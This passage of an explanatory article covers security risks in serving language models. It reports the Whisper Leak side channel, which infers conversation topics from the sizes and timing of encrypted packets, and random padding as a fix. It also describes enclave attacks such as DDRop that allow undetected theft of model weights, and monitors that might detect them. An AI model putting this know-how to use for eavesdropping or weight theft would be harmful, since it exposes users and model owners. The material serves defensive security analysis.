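In an attack called Whisper Leak, Microsoft researchers tested whether a language model's encrypted traffic reveals what a conversation is about. CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports that they collected traffic from more than 21,000 queries to each of 28 models and trained classifiers to recognise a sensitive topic, such as money laundering. They then simulated a realistic mix in which only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. For 17 of the models, the classifier found 5% to 20% of the sensitive conversations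 with no false alarms.

In a million conversations, about 100 would be on the topic. An eavesdropper would identify 5 to 20 of them and could be confident about each, which would be enough for a government looking for people to investigate.

Taint tracking cannot prevent leaks through packet sizes and timing, because the packets contain properly encrypted answers that left by the approved path. The remedy is to make the sizes and timing less informative. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, began adding random amounts of meaningless text to streamed answers.

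### Leaks that nobody would notice

Apple's service shows that a company can run large models in enclaves on several vendors' hardware and open the software to inspection. However, published attacks have broken particular guarantees on real chips, and many of these attacks cost less than a laptop.

The record provides much less evidence about how often secrets have leaked. The attacks described here come from researchers, who publish what they find, and a thief would not. Theft can also be hard to notice, because copying weights leaves the originals in place. After the debug attack in DDRop, the attacker can restore the altered data, and the victim's virtual machine keeps running with its attestation unchanged. If each theft independently had a 10% chance of discovery, ten thefts would have a 35% chance of all going unnoticed.

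Some attacks leave signs. TDXRay causes unusually many page faults and cache misses, and Hornetz and colleagues suggest that a monitor inside the virtual machine could watch for them. A processor like KingsGuard could provide another signal by counting the tainted stores it blocks, but only for leaks its rules cover.
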